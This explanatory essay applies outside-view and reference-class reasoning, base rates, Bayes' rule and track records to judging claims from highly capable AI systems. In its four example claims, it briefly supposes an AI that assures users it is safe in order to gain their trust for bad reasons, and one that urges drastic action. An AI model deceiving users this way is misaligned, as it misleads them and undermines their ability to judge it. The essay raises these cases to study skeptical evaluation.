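# Outside-view and reference-class reasoning for judging claims from highly capable AI

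## How the outside view works and what supports it

The outside view is a way of judging a forecast, plan or claim by how similar cases turned out. It comes from 1970s research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on the psychology of prediction. Transport ministries and forecasting teams now use versions of it to correct estimates that tend to err in one direction. It can also be applied to claims from highly capable AI systems. When a system knows more than the person consulting it, that person often cannot check its argument line by line, and a subtly flawed argument may read as well as a sound one. But the person can still ask how often claims of that kind have proved true.

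The standard illustration comes from a team Kahneman put together in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum in Israel on judgment and decision making. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings they had outlined the syllabus in detail, written a couple of chapters and run a few trial lessons, and felt that things were going well.

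Kahneman then asked everyone in the room to write down how many months the team still needed to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*). The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He next asked the curriculum expert to think of other teams that had tried to build a curriculum where none existed, and to say how long they had taken from a comparable stage. The expert answered that about 40 percent of them had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether anything set the present team apart from those. The expert didn't think so, and said its resources and potential were, if anything, slightly below average. Nobody disputed his figures, but the team carried on without acting on them and finished some eight years later.

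The answers of 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, a judgment based on the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written, those still to write, and the pace so far. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. The earlier curriculum teams are the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. The 40 percent that gave up is a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way. Some writers use these terms more loosely. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that some people say "outside view" when they mean taking account of other people's opinions, or looking at a person from a third-person standpoint. Those are different ideas, since someone can adopt an expert's opinion without counting any cases.

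The story is weak evidence because it covers only one project, and the reference class was whatever one man could recall on the spot. But it shows clearly how the outside view works. The expert's written estimate fell in the same range as everyone else's, even though he already knew statistics that contradicted it. He could use those statistics without knowing what would go wrong. The answer he drew from them also included a possibility that the original question had left out, that the team would never finish.

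### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky set out a procedure for this kind of problem in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that became a journal article in 1979. The report explains planners' optimism partly by simple arithmetic. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If a plan has twenty independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going smoothly, the whole plan goes smoothly only about 36 percent of the time. People who think through a plan step by step do not notice how these risks accumulate, and they rarely allow enough for delays.

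Their remedy keeps the inside view and corrects it. They describe an analyst questioning an expert, here a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a book, in five steps:

1. Choose a reference class. It might be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A broad class gives better statistics and a poorer comparison. How to choose, and what to do when people disagree about it, is a large question in its own right.
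2. Estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class, meaning the average and how widely results spread around it.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular to this case.
4. Estimate how well intuitions of this sort predict results. The measure is the correlation r between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when predictions are worthless and 1 when they put every case in exactly the right place.
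5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, by an amount that depends on r.

The last step uses this formula:

corrected estimate = class mean + r × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

Suppose books in the category sell 4,000 copies on average and the publisher's intuitive estimate for a new one is 12,000. If records of past predictions exist, he can use them to calculate r, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If not, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking him how often he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better. If he thinks 80 percent of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

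The factor r comes from ordinary regression. If we measure both the impression a manuscript makes and its later sales in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction of sales is r times the impression. People tend instead to predict sales as extreme as the impression. If only 5 percent of manuscripts have impressed an editor more, he will predict sales in the top 5 percent. This sets r at 1, as though only the quality he noticed affected sales.

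For the curriculum team, take a class mean of 8 years, an intuition of 2 years and an r of 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 would roughly fit people who, shown two such projects, could pick the quicker one 65 percent of the time. The corrected estimate is 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8), which is 6.2 years. With worthless intuitions it would be 8, and with perfect ones it would stay at 2. (The 8 years is an average over teams that finished, so the 40 percent chance of giving up has to stand beside the answer as a separate number.)

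The corrected figure is still nearly two years short of what happened, partly because 0.3 is an invented value, but also because the formula assumes that intuitive guesses are about right on average across the class. It corrects only for giving an impression full weight when impressions predict poorly. If every curriculum team guesses two years at this stage, and teams that finish take eight, then a guess of two years gives no reason to think that this team will be quicker than the others. Comparing its guess with the average guess, rather than the average outcome, would give a forecast of eight years. Kahneman and Tversky offer a test that catches this problem, which is to compare the share of cases in the class that look more promising than this one with the share that turned out better than the prediction. The curriculum expert rated his team slightly below average, yet the team predicted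 it would finish faster than every completed project he could recall.

Kahneman and Tversky also addressed the objection that a forecaster who follows the procedure will hardly ever predict an exceptional result. This objection matters a good deal for claims from very capable systems. They replied that someone with fallible judgment can catch a few exceptional cases in advance only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional, which in most situations does more harm than good. That may not hold where missing the rare exception would be very harmful. They also acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated the method, and that some questions, such as when medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia, had little or no relevant reference class.

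### Evidence from deadlines, budgets and forecasts

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect one's own project to run to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The classic measurements come from Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all close to finishing an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 more days and took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met it. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true gap was wider.

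The same students' predictions correlated with their actual times at 0.77, so those who expected to take longer tended to do so. This shows a weakness of the five-step formula in real data. An analyst using it with a correlation of 0.77 would leave the estimates mostly alone, though they were three weeks too short on average. A source can therefore rank cases well and still be badly wrong about their overall level, and only a comparison with outcomes reveals that error.

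In a follow-up on everyday tasks with about a hundred students, Buehler and colleagues also asked how confident the students were of finishing on time. For school projects, their average confidence was 74.1 percent, but they finished only 37.1 percent of the projects on time. For tasks such as fixing a bicycle, their average confidence was 69.9 percent, and they finished 42.5 percent on time. The students were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence didn't match their results. When a well-calibrated person is 80 percent confident in each of many claims, about 80 percent of those claims are true. Telling some students in advance that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference. *Backward planning* reports in its literature review that later studies found the same underestimation of completion times across personal, academic and work tasks.

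In a third study, the students spoke their thoughts aloud while making these predictions. Of the thoughts they voiced, 71 percent were about their plans for the task and how it would go, and 7 percent were about past experience of any kind.

A fourth study is the most useful because it tested a remedy. The researchers gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. The third recalled this too, then worked out what finishing date that habit implied for this assignment and described a plausible way they might end up finishing then.

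Recall alone had almost no effect. Students who only recalled past tasks said they normally finished about a day before the deadline, yet predicted they would finish this one much earlier. Of these students, 38.1 percent met their prediction, against 29.3 percent of those given no prompt. Students who had to connect the past with the present task showed no average bias (they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0), and 60 percent met their prediction. But their predictions were no more accurate. The typical error was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 in the group given no prompt, because they now guessed too long about as often as too short. They would have been far too pessimistic if they had predicted their usual finishing time, so a pure outside view would have done worse than the mixture of inside and outside views they arrived at. In the last experiment of the series, observers who predicted when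 somebody else would finish relied more on that person's history, and they erred in the other direction by expecting the work to take too long.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, and his colleagues collected the costs of 258 transport projects and reported in 2002 that road and rail schemes had cost on average 20 to 45 percent more than planned. ATAP, the Australian guidance on transport appraisal, cites this result as a reason for concern. In 2004 the British Department for Transport made the outside view part of its procedure. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004) gave planners an "uplift" for each type of project, a percentage to add to the budget at the time of decision. For a motorway estimated at £100 million, planners budget £115 million if they accept an even chance of overspending, or £132 million if they want the risk below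 20 percent.

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which now holds Flyvbjerg's database, updated the figures for the department in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The table compares the 2004 uplifts with the cost overruns in the larger dataset.

| Project type | Projects, 2004 | Uplift for 50% / 80% certainty, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | Median / 80th-percentile overrun, 2020 |
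|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |

The median for rail halved when the class grew from 46 projects to 355, while the 80th percentile barely moved. The two collections may differ in make-up as well as size, but the change shows that a base rate is itself an estimate. A single figure can also leave out most of what matters. The median project among the 5,303 information-technology projects in the 2020 data cost what its planners had estimated, but the average overrun was 42 percent because a minority went far over budget.

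Overruns prove that the original budgets were too low, but there is less evidence that adding an uplift improves forecasts for new projects. The 2020 update cites an improvement in cost forecasts across 420 building projects in Turkey, a more reliable estimate for one hydropower dam, and samples of nine and ten offshore wind farms. It concludes that the method beats the alternatives only if the new project resembles the class, the projects are large enough and the class has enough members, and that the best forecasts combine outside and inside views. A firm that maintains the database has an interest in the method, so the conditions the update places on the method are more credible than its praise for it.

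Flyvbjerg discusses two reasons transport budgets may come out low: planners may deceive themselves, or they may shade the figures to win approval. The uplift is the same either way, because it is based on how past budgets compared with final costs. This independence from motive carries over well to other sources of doubtful claims.

The best experiment on teaching people to reason this way came from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a training module of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes and base rates. They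 measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

Trained forecasters did better than the control group every year. In the first year the control group averaged 0.42 and the trained group 0.38 (lower is better), an improvement of 10 percent. In the following years the gains were 12, 6 and 7 percent. Each group had between about 100 and 200 members. The gains were modest, but the training was very short, and some commentators thought the questions were impossible to forecast. Mellers and colleagues, who studied the same tournaments, found that training improved both calibration and resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

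The outside view's share of this improvement is harder to determine. In the first year, another group was trained to build scenarios and question assumptions, with no lesson on base rates, and it improved by 11 percent. In the fourth year, the trained forecasters could tick a box for the principle behind each forecast, and those who ticked "comparison classes" had markedly better scores than those who ticked nothing. But this is a correlation in self-reports, and the forecasters who ticked that box may have differed from the others in skill or care. Chang and colleagues warn against crediting one principle with the effect of the whole training package.

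All of this evidence concerns a fairly narrow type of question. The outcomes were known within days, months or at most some years, everyone agreed on what had happened, and there were many similar earlier cases. In the studies of deadlines and budgets, most errors also ran in the same direction, which is when correcting toward the average helps most. Nobody in these studies was judging a proof, a moral argument or the statements of a source much better informed than themselves. The studies give good reason to distrust a detailed and confident story when similar stories have usually turned out wrong. How far that applies to an AI system's claims depends on whether one can find similar cases and on the system's past performance.

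### From a base rate to a probability

Deadlines and budgets are quantities, and one can slide them toward an average. A claim is true or false. What changes is the probability one gives it, and to update is to change that probability because of new evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, governs the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99, one chance for the claim against ninety-nine against it. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

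odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should not change the probability assigned to the claim.

Suppose that 1 in 100 claims of a certain kind are true, and that a source endorses 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. Before the source judges a new claim of this kind, the odds that it is true are 1 to 99. If the source endorses it, multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 percent.

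Counting cases helps explain this figure, which many people find too low for a source that sounds so reliable. Among 10,000 such claims, 100 are true, and the source says yes to 90 of them. The other 9,900 are false, and it says yes to 5 percent of those, or 495. So only 90 of its 585 yeses are right. People confuse the share of false claims that get a yes with the share of yeses that are wrong. The first is only 5 percent, but false claims are so common here that wrong yeses outnumber right ones by more than five to one.

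The answer depends heavily on both the base rate and the source's error rate. If half of the claims in the class are true, a yes from the same source raises the probability to about 95 percent. If only 1 in 1,000 are true, a yes raises it to less than 2 percent. If the base rate stays at 1 in 100 but the source's error rate on false claims falls from 5 percent to half a percent, the probability after a yes is roughly 65 percent. A claim with a low base rate can therefore still be believable, but the lower the base rate, the stronger the evidence has to be.

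Chang and colleagues give an example where the base rate would have been worth working out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence, but wrongly, that the country had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, 26 of the world's 194 countries, or about 13 percent, had such weapons. To raise the probability for Iraq from 13 to 95 percent, the evidence would have had to be about 120 times more probable if Iraq had the weapons than if it did not. Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons would have supplied part of that factor. Chang and colleagues point out that no record shows the analysts considering a base rate.

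Bayes' rule also uses the inside view. The base rate sets the starting odds, which are then multiplied by a likelihood ratio based on the details of the case. For an argument, this ratio is how much more often one would meet an argument this good when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Each further piece of evidence can contribute another ratio, provided that ratio takes account of the earlier evidence. For example, two arguments that rest on the same mistaken premise are not independent evidence. Kahneman and Tversky caution that a base rate is a fact about a class of cases, whereas the "prior" probability in Bayes' rule is whatever one believed before the latest evidence arrived. The two coincide only for someone who knows nothing about the case except that it belongs to the class.

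### One record and four new claims

Consider an AI system that has made 1,000 claims which people have since checked, of which 950 proved right. That is part of its track record. The complete track record would also say how those 1,000 came to be the ones that people checked. The system now makes four new claims to a user who knows much less than it does:

- (a) It presents a proof of a mathematical problem that has been open for decades.
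- (b) It forecasts that a large bank will fail within two years.
- (c) It concludes that a practice most people accept is a grave moral wrong, and that the user ought to take drastic action against it at once.
- (d) It asserts that it is itself safe to trust.

The system was right in 950 of its 1,000 past assertions, but that share depends partly on how easy the questions were, so it can't simply be used as the probability that each new claim is true. Suppose half of the statements the system might have endorsed in that earlier work were true. By Bayes' rule, its endorsement must then have carried a likelihood ratio of 19 for it to be right 95 percent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If 90 percent of the statements were true instead, the odds were already 9 to 1 before the system gave any opinion, and a likelihood ratio of just over 2 would produce the same record. For a new claim from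 a class where 1 in 100 is true, the first ratio gives a probability of about 16 percent and the second about 2 percent. Both calculations assume that the system can tell true from false as well on the new claim as it did on the old ones, which might be false for any of the four.

The four claims also differ in what a user could do besides consult the record. The proof is a checkable claim, meaning that people can settle whether it is true by proof, experiment or outcome, without trusting the source. Mathematicians can go through it themselves or run a proof-checking program on it, and once they have finished, the base rate for announced solutions to famous problems no longer matters. The forecast is also checkable, but only after two years, and a depositor has to decide before then.

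For the moral conclusion, even the count is in doubt, because saying how often arguments for drastic action have proved right requires a view about which of those actions were right. People who disagree about the conclusion may therefore disagree about the count. The system's assurance about itself has a different problem, which is that an honest system would give it if asked, and so would a system trying to gain its user's trust for bad reasons. The assurance is about equally probable whether it is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and hearing it should barely change the user's opinion of the system.

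## Which reference class an AI's claim belongs to

A single claim belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ widely. The proof in claim (a) is a statement by a particular AI system, a statement about mathematics, an attempt on a problem that experts have failed to solve, and an announcement that the system's developer would probably like people to believe. Each description picks out a different set of past cases. Philosophers call the question of which set to use the reference class problem.

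The English logician John Venn discussed the problem of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics could be correct, but they support opposite answers about whether he should go to Madeira.

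In *The Theory of Probability*, published in English in 1949, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave what became the standard advice, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, if such statistics exist for them. Reichenbach acknowledged that, without those statistics, the known rates for Englishmen and for people with consumption do not determine the rate for Englishmen with consumption. They may be such a small part of both groups that nearly all of them could thrive in Madeira, or nearly all could suffer, without much effect on either known rate. A logician can then only advise people to collect the missing statistics.

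In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem also troubles people who don't equate probability with frequency. The classical interpretation of probability divides the favourable cases by all the equally possible ones, and somebody has to choose the cases. The logical interpretation measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a statement, so the answer varies with the evidence used. The propensity interpretation treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and people can describe the same set-up in more or less detail. If probability is a person's degree of belief, we still have to decide which statistics that belief ought to match. A theory that permits any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it gives no guidance. He proposes that every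 probability is conditional, so anyone who asks how probable the proof is has to specify the condition. He concedes that this leaves open which condition to choose.

### Several base rates for one proof

Suppose the system's 1,000 checked claims consist of 950 ordinary ones, which a competent specialist could have settled, and 50 answers to problems that experts had tried and failed to solve. The system was right about 930 of the ordinary claims (about 98 percent) but only 20 of the hard ones (40 percent). Together, these make up the 950 correct claims in its overall record of 95 percent.

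The proof belongs with the hard ones, so the estimate for it falls from 95 to 40 percent, though nothing about the system or the proof has changed. The 95 percent was high mainly because people had asked the system so many ordinary questions. If they had asked 500 of each kind, and it had done equally well on each kind, the same system would have an overall record of 69 percent. (Fifty cases also leave a wide margin of error around the 40 percent.)

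The estimate falls again if the class is all announced solutions of famous mathematical problems. Both amateurs and professionals announce such solutions, and most turn out to contain a mistake. There is no complete count, but if 1 in 100 is right, this class gives the proof a 1 percent chance of being correct. The class fits the type of claim well, but it is a poor fit for the source because most of those solutions came from people with nothing like the system's record.

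Bayes' rule can combine what we know about the source with what we know about the type of claim. Suppose that, before we know whether the system endorses it, a proposed answer to a problem like the 50 has a one in ten chance of being right. The system's endorsement then raises the odds from 1:9 to 20:30, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:99 for a famous problem by 6 gives odds of 6:99, or a probability of about 6 percent. The one in ten is invented, and the system may judge famous problems less accurately than the 50, but combining the system's record with the base rate for famous problems is still better than using only one of them.

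Two more classes fit nearly everything an AI system tells a user. One is claims by a party with an interest in being believed, such as a dealer's description of a used car. An AI system's claims fit this class because its developer earns money when people rely on it. The other is advice from someone far more knowledgeable than the listener, such as a doctor's diagnosis. The first class is a reason to discount a claim and the second a reason to accept it, but a claim can belong to both, as when a surgeon recommends an operation that she will be paid to perform. Nobody can look up a base rate for either class, since no list exists of all the advice that experts or interested parties have given.

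| Reference class for the proof | Share right | Main weakness as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 checked claims by the system | 95% | Nearly all were much easier |
| Its 50 answers to problems experts could not solve | 40% | Few cases, and perhaps none as hard |
| All announced solutions of famous problems | 1% (assumed) | Most came from other sources |
| Claims by a party with an interest | No count | Mathematicians can check a proof whoever offers it |
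| Advice from someone far more knowledgeable | No count | Most such advice concerns routine matters |

### Whether a rough class is better than none

People often argue about which reference class fits a claim that is unlike anything before it, whereas transport planners seldom argue over whether a motorway belongs with other roads. Two of the main figures in that argument are Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the discussion site LessWrong. On a mailing list in October 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view needs data that come close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that no such data exist for predicting when AI will arrive.

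Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons don't need anything so strict. One could collect predictions of events that the forecasters had called unlike any existing event, count how many came true, see how long they took, and run a regression on their other features. Yudkowsky rejected this in the same thread, writing that if the class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view.

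People who want to exempt a claim from its base rate usually say that it is exceptional. Hanson's class is ingenious because it treats these exemptions as a group with its own base rate. He proposed counting such cases but did not report a count.

In the LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the pseudonymous user taw (2009) showed how much a judgement can depend on the choice of reference class. If climate scientists belong with mainstream scientists, they are very probably right. If they belong with highly politicised science, taw thought, the chance that they are completely wrong is orders of magnitude higher. If they belong with scientific-sounding predictors of doom, they are almost certainly wrong. These rates were taw's impressions, and all three classes leave out the direct evidence about the climate. Commenters also disputed which cases belonged in the classes.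 One objected that the well-known failed predictions about overpopulation and oil had never been a consensus in the scientific literature.

Despite this example, taw maintained in the comments that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view people can realistically manage. Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps putting the case back into its own preferred class. He advised people to look inside the thing itself and ask what causes what. Another commenter, CronoDAS, pointed out that this is sometimes too hard. If a well-funded group insisted that gold atoms have 78 protons instead of 79, a bright sixteen-year-old in a classroom could only judge which people were more credible. Yudkowsky answered that the student should work out whose authority to trust about the experimental results, and go on from there. Someone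 consulting a highly capable AI system is often in the student's position, so the advice to look inside has limited use for the claims where they most need help.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), an invented critic tells Plato that the engineers who first landed a craft on the Moon had no earlier landings to count, so they calculated from parts whose behaviour they understood. Plato replies that we trust such calculations because engineers have often calculated successfully before. Similarly, a user who can't follow an AI system's derivation may still know how often its derivations of that kind have held up, and can use that base rate to decide how much to trust this one.

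The critic also argues that if two people name different reference classes and each finds his own self-evident, neither can show the other to be wrong. Arguing about mechanisms would at least produce predictions that someone can test. Yudkowsky ends the exchange with Plato's reply that two people who agree about mechanisms may both be wrong.

Yudkowsky's clearest statement of when base rates work is in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). His example is students who plan to finish essays early but usually finish just before the deadline. Forecasting the next essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar ones. The new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and much the same forces affect all of them.

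Yudkowsky contrasts this with forecasts about AI that improves itself. In his account, taw classed belief in such a development with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed the development itself with earlier jumps in growth. The number of human hunters had doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860, and the industrial economy about every 15. He extrapolated to a next phase with a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that anyone expecting continuity will look far too conservative. The three classes give incompatible forecasts, and we can't use studies of student essays to choose between them.

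Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, where outside views rely on surface features whose usefulness is widely known and inside views rely on longer chains of inference. He thought the way forward was to discuss how reliable and how ambiguous each side's concepts are, and how well other people have done using them. Yudkowsky did not object to that, but he objected to searching for a class that supports a conclusion one already holds and then claiming the authority of the experiments for it.

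The experiments on deadlines and budgets support Yudkowsky's view of where the outside view has been shown to work. They don't show that reasoning about mechanisms does better elsewhere. When taw asked for evidence that it does, Hanson joined the request, asking for a data set of past disputes. The barrel test is a usable way to distinguish between AI claims. A new routine calculation resembles the system's 950 ordinary claims about as closely as they resemble one another, so their base rate deserves a lot of weight. The proof may differ in difficulty from all 50 hard claims, in which case their 40 percent is a rough starting point that further evidence can easily move. Much of the quarrel was over whether a base rate should end the inquiry, but under Bayes' rule it is a prior to be updated on further evidence.

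A Substack essay, *But AI is Different*, takes Hanson's side against arguments that AI poses extreme risks. It argues that people can escape any base rate by imagining a future system so powerful that the comparison fails, and that no observation can then count against them. An AI agent called Luci, which disclosed its stake in the matter, replied in a comment that forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as poorly supported as exempting it from one. In Luci's view, this leaves wide uncertainty and no reason for confident dismissal.

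The same two errors can occur with a single claim. Suppose the system says that the failure rate of famous proofs doesn't apply to it because human mathematicians produced those proofs. That might be correct, but the argument comes from the system being judged. If the user accepts it without being able to check it, they are in effect letting the system choose its own base rate.

### What people mean when they appeal to the outside view

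Some of these disputes arise because people use "outside view" to mean several different activities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made this complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people had described as taking the outside view. Besides counting similar cases, the list included extending a trend, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, deferring to a crowd or a market, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive was on both this list and his list of inside views.

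Kokotajlo didn't object to any of these activities in themselves, but he thought the good reputation of counting cases had spread to the others without justification. For example, someone who thinks AI researchers lean toward early dates and moves an estimate later to compensate has chosen the size of the correction by intuition, whereas the experiments tested corrections that came from data. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and recommended replacing both that term and "inside view" with more exact words. After a comment from Yudkowsky, he added "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weak similarities, such as asking whether AI is more like a technology or a new intelligent species.

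Claim (c), about a grave moral wrong, shows why the distinction matters. A user who rejects it "on the outside view" might mean that most past arguments for drastic action were mistaken, that most people disagree with it, or that it sounds like something a cult would preach. The first is a claim about a base rate, and other people can ask which cases the user counted. The second is deference to other people's conclusion, and if most people accept the practice, their rejection of an argument against it adds little. The third is a reaction to strangeness, and every correct moral criticism of a common practice probably sounded strange to somebody at first.

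Two later LessWrong reviews of *Taboo "Outside View"* defended the wider term. One reviewer had found the distinction between outside and inside views very helpful for reaching accurate beliefs, and argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody wants to abolish those words. This reviewer would have asked speakers only to stop and consider whether they could be more specific. The other reviewer thought the two lists really did differ, because the activities on the outside list involve looking for patterns and treating them as evidence, while those on the inside list involve looking for mechanisms and reasoning about causes. In this reviewer's usage, neither label implies that the reasoning is good or that science supports it.

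Kokotajlo called the moderate version very sensible but stood by his own. He granted that the items on each list might have something in common, but doubted that this affected how much one should trust the reasoning. He has the better argument on this point. The second reviewer's distinction is useful for describing an argument, but the measured gains came from particular procedures, and a trend line or a feeling of strangeness doesn't bring the same gains just because it also concerns patterns.

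### Four ways of choosing

The simplest safeguard is to choose the reference class before hearing the claim. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* notes that the problem disappears when people agree on classes in advance, as they reasonably can for the cost of public projects. A user could decide beforehand to give any answer to a problem experts have failed to solve a 40 percent starting chance of being correct. That prevents the user from picking a class to support a conclusion they like or dismiss one they don't.

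The weakness is that someone has to foresee what kinds of claim will come up, and a very capable system may well produce one that fits no category. Someone must also decide where each new claim belongs, and a claim can belong to more than one category. For climate predictions, the post used one class for the physical effects and another for the effects on human welfare. Claim (c) likewise combines factual statements about a practice, a moral judgment and a recommendation to act immediately. The system's record on ordinary facts may be relevant to the factual statements but not to the judgment or the recommendation.

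Another option is to choose the reference class by past accuracy. In the comments on taw's post, Hanson proposed collecting a history of disputed topics, coding each for features such as politicisation, and testing which features had predicted who was right. The 1,000 checked claims allow a small version of this test, using the Brier score, where lower is better. Giving every claim 95 percent would have scored 0.095, while giving the ordinary claims 98 percent and the hard ones 40 percent would have scored about 0.063. On the 50 hard claims alone, the scores are 1.085 and 0.48, so splitting by difficulty helps most where the stakes are probably highest. A fair test would use new claims, because splitting old ones more finely always improves the fit, and a separate class for every claim would fit them perfectly.

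This works less well for an individual claim. Suppose the system got 12 of the 20 mathematical problems among the 50 hard ones right, and 8 of the other 30. Suppose also that it got 12 of the 20 recent problems right, and 8 of the 30 that had been open for decades. Splitting by field and splitting by age then give the same Brier score. But the proof concerns an old problem in mathematics, so the split by field gives it a 60 percent chance of being right and the split by age gives it 27 percent. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of science, similarly concludes that statistical methods in general can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case.

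Many forecasters would use several classes. Kahneman, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise the same. If the statistics from different classes agree, the answer is probably about right, and if they differ, "you need to do some more thinking." Luke Muehlhauser suggested in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) that forecasters combine several outside views and then adjust the result. *Combining forecasts* shows one way to combine them, using the example of whether a bestselling book would stay in the top three. The class with the most data was the least similar to the book, so the method scores each class out of ten for its data and its similarity, then takes a weighted average.

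For the proof, a user who scored the 95, 40 and 1 percent classes at 3, 7 and 5 would get 38 percent, while another who scored them at 1, 5 and 8 would get 22 percent. Averaging limits the damage from one very bad choice, but people who disagreed over classes can still disagree over weights, and anyone can shift the result by adding another class that resembles a favourable one. The average may also be far from the truth even when every rate is correct. For John Smith it would be 50 percent, regardless of the true rate for Englishmen with consumption in Madeira. A commenter on taw's post, SilasBarta, preferred to multiply the Bayesian factors from each class and discount for the overlap between them. That is sounder in principle, but it requires knowing the size of the overlap.

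Reichenbach's advice suggests narrowing the class until the data run short, and another commenter, cousin_it, similarly told taw to take the intersection of the competing classes. For the proof, the intersection is old problems in mathematics. Say the record contains 8 of them and the system solved 3, or 38 percent. That gives one estimate in place of the conflicting 60 and 27 percent, but one more success would have raised it to 50. If the class is restricted again, to problems in the same branch of mathematics, there may be one case left or none. The phrase "reliable statistics" leaves open how many cases are enough. Narrowing also lets people choose flattering details. The software manager in Yudkowsky's dialogue, for example, might say that his project belongs with those run by managers as wise as himself.

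When so few cases are left, their details are more informative than their number. If the system's five wrong answers to old mathematical problems all failed at the same kind of step, such as applying a known theorem where its conditions don't hold, the mathematicians checking the new proof should check steps of that kind first.

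## What a record of checked claims can establish

A record is easiest to use when new claims are of the same kind as the old ones and the source has no reason to mislead anyone. Each new claim is then like a random draw from the same pool, and the only unknown is the share of claims in the pool that are correct. Even so, a record gives a range of plausible error rates rather than a single rate, and how wide that range is depends mainly on how many claims people have checked.

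### From a count to a probability

The oldest formula for this problem is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 1770s. If s of n checked claims were right, the probability that the next one is right is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the system with 950 right out of 1,000, this gives 951/1,002, or 94.9 percent. For the system's 50 answers to problems that experts had failed to solve, 20 of which were right, it gives 40.4 percent.

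The formula follows from Bayes' rule if, before any results come in, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a source with no record gets 50 percent and a source that has never been wrong gets less than 100. In his best-known example, Laplace took 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood why it rises.

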